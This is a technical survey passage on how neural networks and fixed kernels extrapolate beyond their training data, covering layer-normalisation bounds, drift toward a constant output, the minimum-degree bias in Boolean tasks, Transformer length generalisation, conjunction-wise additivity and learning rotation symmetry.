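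A bound on the kernel gives a bound on the prediction. Write the fit as f(x) = β·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of the kernel's features and β the vector of their weights. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x)| ≤ ‖β‖ · ‖φ(x)‖ = ‖f‖ · √K(x, x).

The squared norm ‖f‖² is yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X) and M the largest absolute label, this is at most nM²/λ. Combining the two steps gives

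|f(x)| ≤ M√(nC/λ).

In the two-point example, M, C and λ are all 1 and n is 2, so the bound is √2, or about 1.414. The prediction in the last row of the table approaches this value.

The paper gives a different bound, n√(CM/λ). This cannot be right in general, because multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but this bound by only 10. For one training point with a label of 4 and K(x, x) = C, the printed bound is 2, but the prediction at that point is 4. The error comes from bounding the length of the label vector by √(nM) instead of M√n. The printed bound is guaranteed to hold only when M is no larger than n. The error does not affect the main conclusion that the prediction stays bounded.

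Bounded predictions can still be far from the labels. With 10,000 examples, C = 1 and λ = 0.01, the corrected bound allows predictions up to 1,000 times the largest label. Typical predictions may be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst possible set of labels.

### What normalisation does in trained networks

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with 128 units per hidden layer on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the ordinary ReLU networks extended the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. The predictions of networks with layer normalisation levelled off quickly, and the choice of layer to normalise made little difference.

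They also tried two practical problems. The first was to predict a measure of structural difference for 45,730 proteins from nine physical and chemical properties. They trained the networks only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and compared them with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

| Method | R² on similar proteins | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
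| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The ordinary network made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and its errors increased fastest with protein size. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because a decision tree gives a constant value beyond the last split, yet it had the lowest score on larger proteins. Bounded predictions alone therefore can't explain the advantage of normalisation here.

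The second problem was estimating age from photographs of faces. The researchers trained small networks on top of a frozen image model, using faces from four ethnic categories, and tested them on a fifth. On the fifth, normalising before the first hidden layer gave an R² of 0.47 and normalising before every layer gave 0.42. Both did clearly better than no normalisation, although all the networks performed about equally well on the original four categories. This shift less obviously takes the inputs far outside the training range, so the theory may not explain the improvement.

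The architecture alone limits the output. In a normalised layer of m units, no value can exceed √m, so any fully connected network with finite weights and one such layer has bounded outputs. However it was trained, such a network's output would eventually level off as it did in the toy experiments. The limit could be enormous, though. Ziomek and colleagues proved that no single bound covers all the networks with layer normalisation that reach the lowest possible training loss.

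The proof builds a layer that cancels the effect of normalisation. It gives two units very large constant biases, one positive and one negative. These dominate the standard deviation, so the normalisation divides by nearly the same constant for all ordinary inputs, and the next layer multiplies by that constant. With large enough biases, the network behaves like an unnormalised one up to any chosen distance and fits the training data equally well. Gradient descent in the kernel regime doesn't end at such solutions, because it converges to the fit with the smallest norm. The finite bound M√(nC/λ) therefore depends on the implicit bias of training as well as the architecture.

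### Drift towards a constant

Tests on images and text show a different pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as test inputs became less like the training data, network outputs often moved towards a single value, close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best prediction for a model that ignores its input. For squared error it is the average training label, and for a classifier trained in the usual way it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

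The researchers trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on product reviews, across eight data sets and three loss functions. The shifts included blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to separate the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier separated them, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the optimal constant.

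In one experiment, networks predicted a mean and a variance for each input. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, which ruled out the simple explanation that outputs just shrink. A rise is expected if the output is approaching the best constant, which has a high variance. The evidence from product reviews is weaker because the researchers enlarged the shift by keeping only the test reviews that a model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

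Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. On training inputs, a layer's representation lies mostly in the few directions that the next weight matrix amplifies. The representation of a rotated digit or a noisy photograph lies less in these directions, so the weights shrink it. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer, and the biases, which don't depend on the input, come to dominate the output. When they set a late representation to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant.

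The internal measurements showed the same trends in a large ImageNet network and in smaller networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither, so the drift is a different effect from the levelling off that layer normalisation causes.

A theorem for deep ReLU classifiers without biases supports the same conclusion. It shows that gradient descent favours weight matrices in which one direction dominates, more so in deeper and wider networks. If an input's representation has little or no component along that direction in even one layer, the output is small. If a bias is added to the last layer, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or 1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the full training set.

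### Does a fixed kernel drift too?

This explanation applies only to trained networks. In a wide network with random weights and no biases, the size of a representation depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so an unfamiliar image of normal brightness produces a representation about as large as a familiar image does. Training creates the directions that only familiar inputs lie along.

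But a fixed kernel can also produce the drift, for another reason. Suppose n training inputs have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, and a test input of the same length is at right angles to all of them. Under the ReLU kernel without biases, the test input's similarity to every training input is 0.16 times its similarity to itself. The interpolator then predicts the average training label multiplied by

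0.16n/(0.84 + 0.16n).

With 100 training examples, the prediction is 95% of the average label, and the average label is the constant that minimises squared error. The test input is equally similar to every training point, so the prediction gives their labels equal weight. Ziomek and colleagues suggest a similar link to the results on images, because in very high dimension the ReLU kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length.

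So the drift alone is not evidence of learned features. The measurements inside the networks are better evidence, because a kernel fixed at random initialisation has no counterpart to representations that shrink on unfamiliar inputs. The two explanations also differ on what makes an input unfamiliar. With the fixed kernel, this depends on the angle between two lists of pixel values, while in the trained network it depends on which features training has made the weights amplify.

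In the same example, making the test input 100 times longer without changing its direction also makes the prediction 100 times larger, or 95 times the average label. The drift is compatible with this linear growth because the prediction moves towards a constant when the input turns away from the training data, and grows when the input gets longer. The experiments on simple functions lengthened the inputs, whereas shifts between image data sets mostly change their direction, because pixels have a limited range. A rotated digit, for instance, has almost the same length as the original.

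Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a model more cautious. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible response, which was 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining. As the images became less familiar, the networks declined more often, and they received more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never declined.

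This protection fails when an unfamiliar input matches the learned directions. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels to increase a network's error as much as possible. The altered digits were easy to tell apart from the training data, yet their representations were larger than those of normal digits and the outputs were further from the constant. Random noise had a similar effect in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Adding random bright and dark pixels made it predict higher ages, whereas blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

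## Which rule does a network choose where it has seen no data?

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study functions of d variables that each equal 1 or −1. They split the 2^d possible inputs into two parts, train on every input in one part with correct labels, and test on the other, a setting they call generalization on the unseen. This split makes it clearer what a network has had no chance to learn than a test on photographs would, because an unfamiliar photograph still shares edges and textures with the training photographs. A network that fits the seen part perfectly has nothing more to learn from it, so its predictions on the unseen part depend only on its implicit bias.

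The main example is a majority vote among three voters, who each choose +1 or −1. Voters 1 and 2 never both choose −1 in the training data, which leaves six of the eight possible combinations. For the unseen combination (−1, −1, +1), the majority is −1, but the theory predicts that the network will output +1.

### The minimum-degree interpolator

Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of different inputs, each with its own coefficient. Powers are unnecessary because x² = 1. This sum is the function's Fourier–Walsh expansion, and for the majority of three votes it is

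(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so the last product has degree 3. On the seen votes, at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, which makes (1 − x1)(1 − x2) zero. Multiplying this out gives x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1, and therefore x1x2x3 = x1x3 + x2x3 − x3. Substituting this into the expansion gives a rule of degree 2:

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2.

It agrees with the majority on all six seen votes. At (−1, −1, +1) it gives +1 instead of −1. At (−1, −1, −1) it gives −3, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

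Abbe and colleagues rank exact fits by their degree profile, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. In the voting example, the profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) for the majority and (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0) for the degree-2 rule. Profiles are compared as in alphabetical order, so the lower one is the one with the smaller entry at the first place they differ. There is always exactly one exact fit with the lowest profile, called the minimum-degree interpolator. Here it is the degree-2 rule, even though its squared coefficients add up to 2, compared with 1 for the majority.

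### Why a kernel selects it

A minimum-norm method can still select this rule, because a kernel's norm weights some coefficients more heavily than others. For a random-features model on the full set of ±1 inputs, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the products in the Fourier–Walsh expansion. A product of k inputs enters a hidden unit's output through a product of k random first-layer weights, each typically of size 1/√d. The eigenvalue for a product of k inputs is therefore of order d^(−k), given a suitable activation function.

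The kernel's squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by the eigenvalue of its product. A product with coefficient c and degree k adds about c²d^k to this sum, so each extra input in a product multiplies its contribution by about d. When d is large, the minimum-norm fit shrinks the highest-degree coefficients first, even if this makes the lower-degree ones larger.

If the label is x1x2 and x1 is always 1 in training, then (1 − α)x2 + αx1x2 fits the data exactly for any α. With d inputs, its squared norm is about d(1 − α)² + d²α², which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1), or 6% for 15 inputs and 2.4% for 40. The fit with the smallest norm is therefore almost x2, so when x1 is −1 it predicts nearly the opposite of the right answer.

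If all products had the same eigenvalue, α would be 1/2 and the prediction at x1 = −1 would be zero. Such a kernel gives any two different inputs a similarity of zero, so it predicts zero on every unseen input. The preference for low degree is not always an advantage. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this even split has half the squared error of the low-degree rule.

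The same paper uses this preference to predict the error. When one variable is constant in training, the minimum-degree interpolator ignores it, so it is wrong on the unseen inputs where flipping that variable changes the label. For example, suppose the label is x2x3 if x1 is 1 and x3x4 otherwise, and x2 is fixed at 1 in training. The learned rule is then wrong on half of the inputs with x2 = −1. The errors of fully connected networks and Transformers were quite close to this prediction.

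### What the theorems cover

For random features, Abbe and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm fit approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as the width grows first, and then the number of input variables. The result requires that the true function depend on only a fixed number of those variables, and that the activation give each degree an eigenvalue of the expected order.

ReLU units don't fully meet the last condition. Their eigenvalues for products of odd degree from 3 up are smaller than expected, so a product of degree 3 adds about as much to the norm as one of degree 4. In a test of this, the label was x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6, and x1 was always 1 in training. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned the minimum-degree rule, x2x3 + x4x5x6. The ReLU model also replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, but it gave x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6 equal coefficients.

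They also prove versions of the result for linear networks, whose kernels can change a lot during training. The label is a linear function, one input is fixed at 1, and the lower-degree alternative to that input is a constant. In an ordinary linear model, the constant and the fixed input receive identical gradients, so training from zero divides the effect equally between them. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight with a product of several weights, one per layer, and has a single constant in its last layer. If all parameters start at a small size δ, the gradients of the other weights shrink with δ but the constant's gradient doesn't. The constant therefore fits the effect first, and the coefficient of the fixed input stays near zero.

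The proof of this for fully connected linear networks covers only two layers and requires a condition on the starting weights. For deeper networks it is a conjecture, and the results of an experiment with four layers were consistent with it. In a diagonal network with two layers, the starting kernel favours the constant, whose eigenvalue is 1, over the fixed input, whose eigenvalue is roughly δ². But the network can fit the remaining inputs only if their weights grow far beyond δ, so it leaves the kernel regime, yet still reaches the minimum-degree rule.

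### Experiments on trained networks

No such proof exists for Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the input. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only Transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on three functions of 15 input variables. They used every seen input for training, repeated each run ten times and measured the coefficients of the learned function.

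| Label | Never seen in training | Minimum-degree rule |
|---|---|---|
| x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x3x1 | x1x2x3 = −1 | x3 − 1.25x1 + 1.5x2 |
| x1x2 | x1 = x2 = −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| Sum of all products of three neighbours in a ring | x1 = x2 = x3 = −1 | As the label, with x1x2x3 replaced by x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x1 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1 |

In all three cases the Transformer and the random-features model learned functions very close to the one the minimum-degree rule selects. The ring function stays the same when all the inputs move round by one place, but the lower-degree function the Transformer learned in its place lacks this symmetry. Penalising changes in the output when the inputs are reordered recovered most of the missing product and reduced the error from 8.1 to 0.95.

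*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on x1x2 with five random starts. Accuracy was 100% on seen inputs and 0% on unseen ones, as expected from a rule that gives −3 where the answer is +1. On the majority function, accuracy on unseen votes averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The minimum-degree rule has the right sign on half of those votes, so some runs must not have followed it.

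Other networks kept part of the higher-degree product, which Abbe and colleagues call leakage. Leakage was noticeable in a fully connected network with four hidden layers and in a mean-field network, a very wide two-layer network scaled so that it learns features. For the majority function among 40 inputs, the random-features model learned the minimum-degree rule, the Transformer showed slight leakage, and the other two networks showed considerably more. None of the four recovered the majority function.

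Two details of the leakage don't fit a fixed random-features kernel. For the label x1x2 with (−1, −1) unseen, eigenvalues of exactly d^(−k) would leave 12% of the product in the fit with 15 inputs and 5% with 40. The leakage of the random-features model fell when the number of inputs rose from 15 to 40, but the leakage of the three trained networks hardly changed. The leakage of the fully connected network also rose with the learning rate, although it stayed below one half. With a fixed kernel, the learning rate doesn't affect the fit as long as it is small enough for training to converge.

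How a Transformer handles positions also affects which rule it learns. Abbe and colleagues tried causal attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier ones, and removed the explicit position information. The label was the product of two of the 16 inputs, one of which was fixed at 1. In two of the eight placements of these inputs, the network kept about half of the higher-degree product (0.55 and 0.47), and in most of the others it kept almost none. Restoring the position information lowered the largest value to 0.17. A rule based on degree alone can't produce these differences between placements, because it treats all positions alike.

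### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree rule is much less reliable when the inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, give a very simple failure. The label is always 1, and x1 is always 1 in training, so the minimum-degree fit is the constant 1. If each of the other inputs takes at least three values, a random-features model with the activation (1 + z)² converges instead to

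3/5 + (2/5)x1.

At x1 = −1 it predicts 0.2. In a simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, the two coefficients were 0.62 and 0.37.

The kernel explains these numbers. Squaring a weighted sum produces a constant and the square of every input. When the inputs are ±1, their squares are constants too, so fitting a constant takes only a small norm. With other values, the fit has to cancel the square of each irrelevant input, which takes a much larger norm. The norm gives effective eigenvalues of about 6/d for the constant and 4/d for x1, and the minimum-norm fit divides the label between them in the ratio 6 to 4.

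The result therefore depends on how the symbols are represented. Pushkin and colleagues prove that random features do select a fit of minimum degree if the symbols are evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, of which 1 and −1 are the simplest case. They prove the same for arbitrary real inputs if the first-layer weights are extremely small and the activation is a polynomial with no missing powers. The activation also matters at the usual weight scale. In the example above, sigmoid units learned almost exactly the constant 1, while ReLU units learned 0.56 + 0.43x1.

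Transformers behaved differently from the kernel on the same data. With the constant label and inputs from −2 to 2, the Transformer learned the constant, while the random-features model with the activation (1 + z)² learned a linear function. Pushkin and colleagues then gave the Transformer inputs of −1, 0 or 1 and the label x1x2, with at least one of x1 and x2 equal to 1 in training. The minimum-degree fit is again x1 + x2 − 1, but the learned coefficients were within about 0.02 of

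(x1 + x2 − x1² − x2² + x1x2 + x1²x2²)/2.

This polynomial has degree 4, but on these inputs it equals the smaller of x1 and x2. At (−1, −1) it gives −1, whereas the true label is 1 and the minimum-degree fit gives −3. That run used a larger learning rate than the original experiments on bits. At the original rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but they were not approaching the minimum-degree fit.

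### A conjunction that the rule excludes

Taking the smaller of two values is easy to describe but has a high degree, which suggests that degree is the wrong measure of simplicity for a Transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) supports this with an experiment in which a decoder-only Transformer, which uses causal attention, learns to output 1 if all 20 input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples contain only ones, and the rest have a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits are always 1 in training, so the minimum-degree interpolator ignores them and wrongly outputs 1 when the only 0 is among them. The Transformer classified all such inputs correctly.

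Zhou and colleagues propose that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations a Transformer can carry out easily. For this task, one line that searches the input for a 0 is enough, while ignoring the last five positions would take extra instructions. Zhou and colleagues report that fully connected networks do not behave this way.

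A kernel that treats all positions alike doesn't reproduce the Transformer's result either. Suppose the similarity of two inputs is multiplied by a factor ρ, below 1, for each bit in which they differ, as in a Gaussian kernel. The kernel formula, solved on the 16 distinct training inputs, then predicts exactly ρ for an input whose only 0 is among the last five bits. A broad kernel, with ρ near 1, therefore makes the same mistake as the minimum-degree rule. A narrow kernel predicts nearly 0, but only because its predictions fade to zero away from the data.

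But this kernel is not the Transformer's own NTK. Attention applies the same weights at every position, so the NTK might carry the effect of a 0 from one position to another. Zhou and colleagues tested the minimum-degree rule, so their result doesn't show whether the Transformer's NTK would also fail.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the conjunction is a boundary case, because the label depends on every input. They trained an encoder-only Transformer on a product of four bits with one of them fixed at 1. It almost recovered the true product when those bits were the only inputs, but learned the minimum-degree rule when they added a few irrelevant ones. This is reasonable evidence that irrelevant inputs matter, but the experiment used a product and a different type of Transformer, so it doesn't show what would happen with the conjunction.

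Another candidate, besides degree and program length, is insensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews work that describes a preference for functions with this property, including one account based on the NTK. A drawback of program length is that finding the shortest program for a data set is probably intractable, whereas the minimum-degree interpolator can be calculated directly.

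### Longer inputs

Length generalisation, or solving longer problems than those in the training data, raises the same question. Abbe and colleagues model it with parity, the product of all the bits, and treat the number of −1s as the length. If every training input has at most r of them, the minimum-degree interpolator has degree at most r. With five bits and r = 2, it equals 2s² − 4s + 1, where s is the number of −1s in the input. This matches the parity for s = 0, 1 and 2, but gives 7, 17 and 31 for s = 3, 4 and 5, where the parity is −1, 1 and −1. In experiments with 15 bits, a fully connected network learned less of the full product and more of the lower-degree ones when the training inputs were limited to fewer −1s.

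Zhou and colleagues found that Transformers can extend some tasks to longer inputs. Models that learned to count on sequences of at least 60 numbers continued almost perfectly up to 150. Models trained on parity were no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than any in training. But when the researchers had the model write down the running parity as it went, every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. This fits their account, because each step then needs only a short program.

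*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats a longer problem as one in which bits that were fixed in training begin to vary. Ordinary random features fail whenever the label depends on those bits. This is one of several limits on what a fixed kernel can do with new combinations of familiar parts, but a different architecture can change the outcome.

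For example, let the label be 4x1 + 3x2, with x2 always 1 in training. The minimum-degree rule is 4x1 + 3, which is wrong when x2 is −1. If the model receives only the combination u = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2, the lowest-degree fit is 5u, which is the true rule. (The paper's version also gives the model the perpendicular combination 0.6x1 − 0.8x2, but then the minimum-degree fit is 4x1 + 3 again.)

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a simplified form of attention, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights that depend only on position. If each position has its own parameters, the weights between positions never used in training end at zero. If the weights depend only on the distance between positions, those learned on short inputs also apply to longer ones. The model then succeeds exactly when every distance the label depends on appeared in training. This distance-based model is linear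 in its parameters, so it is a minimum-norm interpolator with a fixed kernel. A fixed kernel can therefore extend a rule to longer inputs if the underlying architecture shares weights in the right way.

Full Transformers trained to copy strings of one to five symbols failed on strings of six to ten when they used distance-based positions alone. They succeeded only with a version that also measured distances from special markers in the text.

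Ma and colleagues built in more specific knowledge by adding a table of adjustable numbers to the attention scores and setting its starting values to favour the interactions each task needs. Accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 100% for both x1x2 and the majority function. Starting the same table at random values did not consistently improve accuracy, so the extra parameters alone did not explain the gain. When they created nearly the same starting pattern through the network's ordinary attention weights, training erased it and accuracy on x1x2 stayed at 0%. The table method requires knowing in advance which inputs should interact.

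## Which generalisations can a fixed kernel not make, and do networks make them?

If the training images include red circles, blue circles and red squares but no blue squares, a blue square is an unseen combination of familiar parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out which rules a fixed kernel can extend to such combinations. Unlike the minimum-degree result, theirs is exact for any number of inputs, and each input can take any number of values.

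They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. If each value of each component has its own input unit, this holds for a Gaussian kernel and for the NTK of an infinitely wide fully connected network. With this encoding, red is no more similar to orange than to blue, so shared components are the only basis for generalising.

### New pairs get a sum

When inputs have two components, the similarity of two inputs is a baseline, plus c for each component they share, plus a further g if they share both. If the kernel is scaled so that 2c + g = 1, c is about 0.37 and g about 0.26 for the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network without biases.

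A kernel model's prediction adds up the coefficients of the training examples, each multiplied by its similarity to the new input. A new pair (z1, z2) never matches a training pair in both components, so g plays no part. The prediction consists of a constant, c times the coefficients of the training pairs that contain z1, and c times the coefficients of those that contain z2. With the constant absorbed into either term, this is

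f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2).

On a training pair, g contributes a third term, f12(z1, z2), specific to that pair. The kernel can therefore fit any training labels, but its prediction for a new pair is just the sum of the other two terms.

With more components, the sum also includes a term for every partial combination that occurred in training. For example, given a new combination of colour, shape and size, the model can use a value for "red and large" if some training input was red and large. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the restriction to such sums conjunction-wise additivity. Their proof holds for any coefficients, so longer training, an explicit penalty or a different loss can't remove the restriction as long as the kernel stays fixed.

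### Order but not equality

Some rules are additive, such as symbolic addition, where each component has a hidden value and the label is the total. A kernel can in principle learn these values from some pairs and add them for others. If the label is instead the product of the values, no sum of per-component terms gives the right answer on all new pairs.

A fixed kernel can generalise correctly on one of two similar tasks but not the other. It can do transitive ordering, where a model learns that A > B and B > C and has to infer that A > C. A model can do this by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other, which is a sum of the required form. Suppose the ReLU kernel is trained on these two comparisons, each in both orders, with label 1 when the larger item comes first and −1 otherwise. It predicts 2c/(1 − c), or about 1.18, for the new pair (A, C), which has the right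 sign. Trained networks can also do this. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes some that generalised perfectly on an ordering task.

In transitive equivalence, a model learns that A = B and B = C and has to infer that A = C. Suppose D = E, E = F and B ≠ E are also in the training data. The new pairs (A, C) and (D, F) should then get positive predictions, and (A, F) and (D, C) negative ones. But if every prediction is a sum,

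f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides contain f1(A), f1(D), f2(C) and f2(F). The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong.

Real features rarely meet the similarity assumption exactly. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore examined 1,800 networks that other researchers had trained to represent shape, size and position separately. They fitted readouts to these features and averaged over 50 random versions of each task. The predictions were close to sums, and none of the models generalised systematically on equivalence.

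### Memorisation leak

A kernel can predict the wrong magnitude even when the rule is a sum. If the hidden values run from −4 to 4 and the training set is the 17 pairs that contain at least one 0, the coefficient of the pair (v, 0) is v/(1 − c). The new pair (3, 4) shares one component with (3, 0) and one with (0, 4), so the prediction is 7c/(1 − c). For the ReLU kernel this is about 4.1, but the correct sum is 7.

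The rest of each label went into the term f12, which is useless for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. If the training set contains every pair that includes at least one of p chosen values, and the values average zero, the prediction for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

pc/(pc + g).

For the ReLU kernel, this factor is 0.59 when p = 1, 0.74 when p = 2 and 0.81 when p = 3. It has the same form as the learned fractions in the formula of Canatar and colleagues, with g as the built-in ridge penalty. The choice of training values makes no difference, because the kernel does not encode that 3 lies between 2 and 4. As a ReLU network with random weights gets deeper, c falls towards zero and the kernel turns into a look-up table for the training pairs.

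### Shortcut bias

The minimum-norm fit can also be the wrong sum. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, each input has a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second does in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The test inputs are new pairs of features in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

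A kernel can solve this task in principle, because training includes every combination of a context with a single feature. But leaving out the test pairs makes the context informative. If all nine such pairs are missing, always answering "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is right for two thirds of the training examples but wrong for every test example. A kernel that strongly represents single components relies on this shortcut and memorises the exceptions, so its test accuracy is 0%. A kernel that represents pairs of components strongly enough scores 100%. The activation function and depth can determine which of these happens.

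### The same tasks with images

Lippl and Stachenfeld then replaced the abstract components with pictures. They trained convolutional networks on pairs or triples of handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers (Transformers that process an image as a set of patches) on combinations of CIFAR-10 photographs. Each component was a random picture from a category, and they reshuffled the categories' roles in each of ten runs. For symbolic addition, they trained the convolutional networks on 20,000 examples and the others on 40,000.

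All three architectures showed the memorisation leak. On new combinations, their average predictions rose roughly linearly with the true sum, but too slowly. More training values made the slope steeper, as the formula predicts. Moving the two pictures further apart also made it steeper, and in the convolutional networks it made the internal representation of each digit more separate. There was no systematic difference between test values inside and outside the training range, with one exception among the larger training sets.

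The context task gave the clearest result:

| Missing feature pairs, out of 9 | Training examples that context alone gets right | Accuracy of the image networks on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | Above chance |
| 4 | 56% | Above chance |
| 9 | 67% | Below chance |

A network that had only failed to learn the rule would score at about chance, so accuracy below chance needs another explanation. A conjunction-wise sum generally explained more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' average predictions. When the digits were close together, the sum fit less well, and accuracy with nine missing pairs rose to about chance.

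These networks were not in the kernel regime. Lippl and Stachenfeld measured the empirical NTK of the convolutional networks before and after training on addition, and found that the share of similarity due to single components had changed substantially. Networks that started with a larger share had a smaller leak, but its size did not follow the formula. The kernel therefore predicts the direction of these errors but not their size.

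Fully connected ReLU networks departed further from the formula. After training on all pairs that contained −4 or 4, they added the remaining values perfectly, whereas the fixed two-layer ReLU kernel would give only 74% of each sum. But they still failed the context task when all nine pairs were missing.

### The task that sums cannot solve

Sums can solve both addition and the context task, so agreement on them can't show that networks are limited to sums. Transitive equivalence can test this because sums can't solve it. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on this task. With large starting weights, which keep a network in the kernel regime, the networks learned the training pairs but failed on new ones. Networks with very small starting weights, which lead to feature learning, generalised correctly because their hidden units came to respond identically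 to equivalent items.

A convolutional network trained on 20,000 pairs of digits did not generalise to new pairs at all when the two digits were on top of each other. Its accuracy on new pairs improved as the distance between the digits grew.

Some ordinary networks therefore exceed the limit that the theorem places on fixed kernels. The theorem also provides a useful test. If a network succeeds on equivalence when its inputs reveal nothing about which items belong together, it has done something its starting kernel could not.

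### A pose missing from one class

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) study a different kind of new combination. They rotated each handwritten digit to equally spaced angles, then removed the upright images of one class, such as the 5s, from the training set and kept every pose of the other nine. A person who had seen that nine kinds of digit stay the same digit at every angle would expect the same of the tenth.

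If the kernel received the digit and the angle as separate components, this would be easy, because the label depends only on the digit. But the kernel compares pixels, and an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

Perin and Deny derive the error for two digits, A and B, with labels 1 and −1. The digits' rotated images can be arranged in a ring that alternates between A and B. Rotating two images by the same angle doesn't change their similarity, so if the two sets are evenly interleaved, each row of the kernel matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves around the ring.

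The error follows in two steps from a standard identity, which says that a kernel interpolator's error on a left-out point is that point's entry in K⁻¹y divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹. The labels 1, −1, 1, −1 are themselves the fastest possible wave, so K⁻¹y is simply y divided by that wave's eigenvalue, λ_fast. All the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal to the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The error, as a fraction of the label, is therefore

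(1/λ_fast) ÷ (average of 1/λ).

The eigenvalue λ_fast measures class separation because, for a given number of angles, it is proportional to the squared distance between the centres of the two digits' images in the kernel's feature space. The average of 1/λ measures the density of the poses, and it is large when the remaining images can almost reproduce the missing one. If the error is below 1, the prediction has the right sign.

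In an example with just two poses, upright and upside down, each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, the two poses of a digit have a similarity of 0.5, and images of different digits have a similarity of 0.3. The eigenvalues are then 2.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the error is 0.80, and the kernel predicts 0.20 for the missing image of A. If the similarity is instead 0.3 between poses of the same digit and 0.5 between different digits, the error is 2.01 and the prediction is −1.01, which has the wrong sign.

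The first case also shows why the complete classes don't help. If the kernel were trained only on the other image of A, it would predict 0.5 for the missing one. Adding both images of B lowers this to 0.20, because the kernel treats them as two more examples with the opposite label. It cannot learn from them that turning a digit upside down preserves its class.

### Rotated digits in trained networks

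Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer on the full ten-class task, leaving out one pose of one class at a time. With eight angles, spaced 45 degrees apart, all three did much worse on the missing pose than on new images of the poses they had seen. Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), instead of the standard 20, did not improve accuracy on the missing pose. Accuracy rose gradually as more angles were added, until the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

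We would expect this gradual rise if the networks relied on similar neighbouring images. A network that learned the symmetry might instead improve suddenly, or succeed with only a few angles. But a nearest-neighbour rule would also improve gradually, so this result alone is weak evidence about the NTK.

Their comparison of individual pairs of digits is more specific. Real digits don't interleave evenly, so they averaged the entries of each kernel matrix to make it circulant. The simple formula still tracked the exact NTK error across many pairs, for networks with one and five hidden layers. It also roughly tracked the errors of a finite network trained with Adam, so it could be used to predict which pairs would be hard.

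With 13 original images per class, the formula no longer predicted the size of the NTK error, although its predictions were still correlated with the error. In a ten-class version with the same number of images, the formula's predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained network with two hidden layers rose similarly as the number of angles increased.

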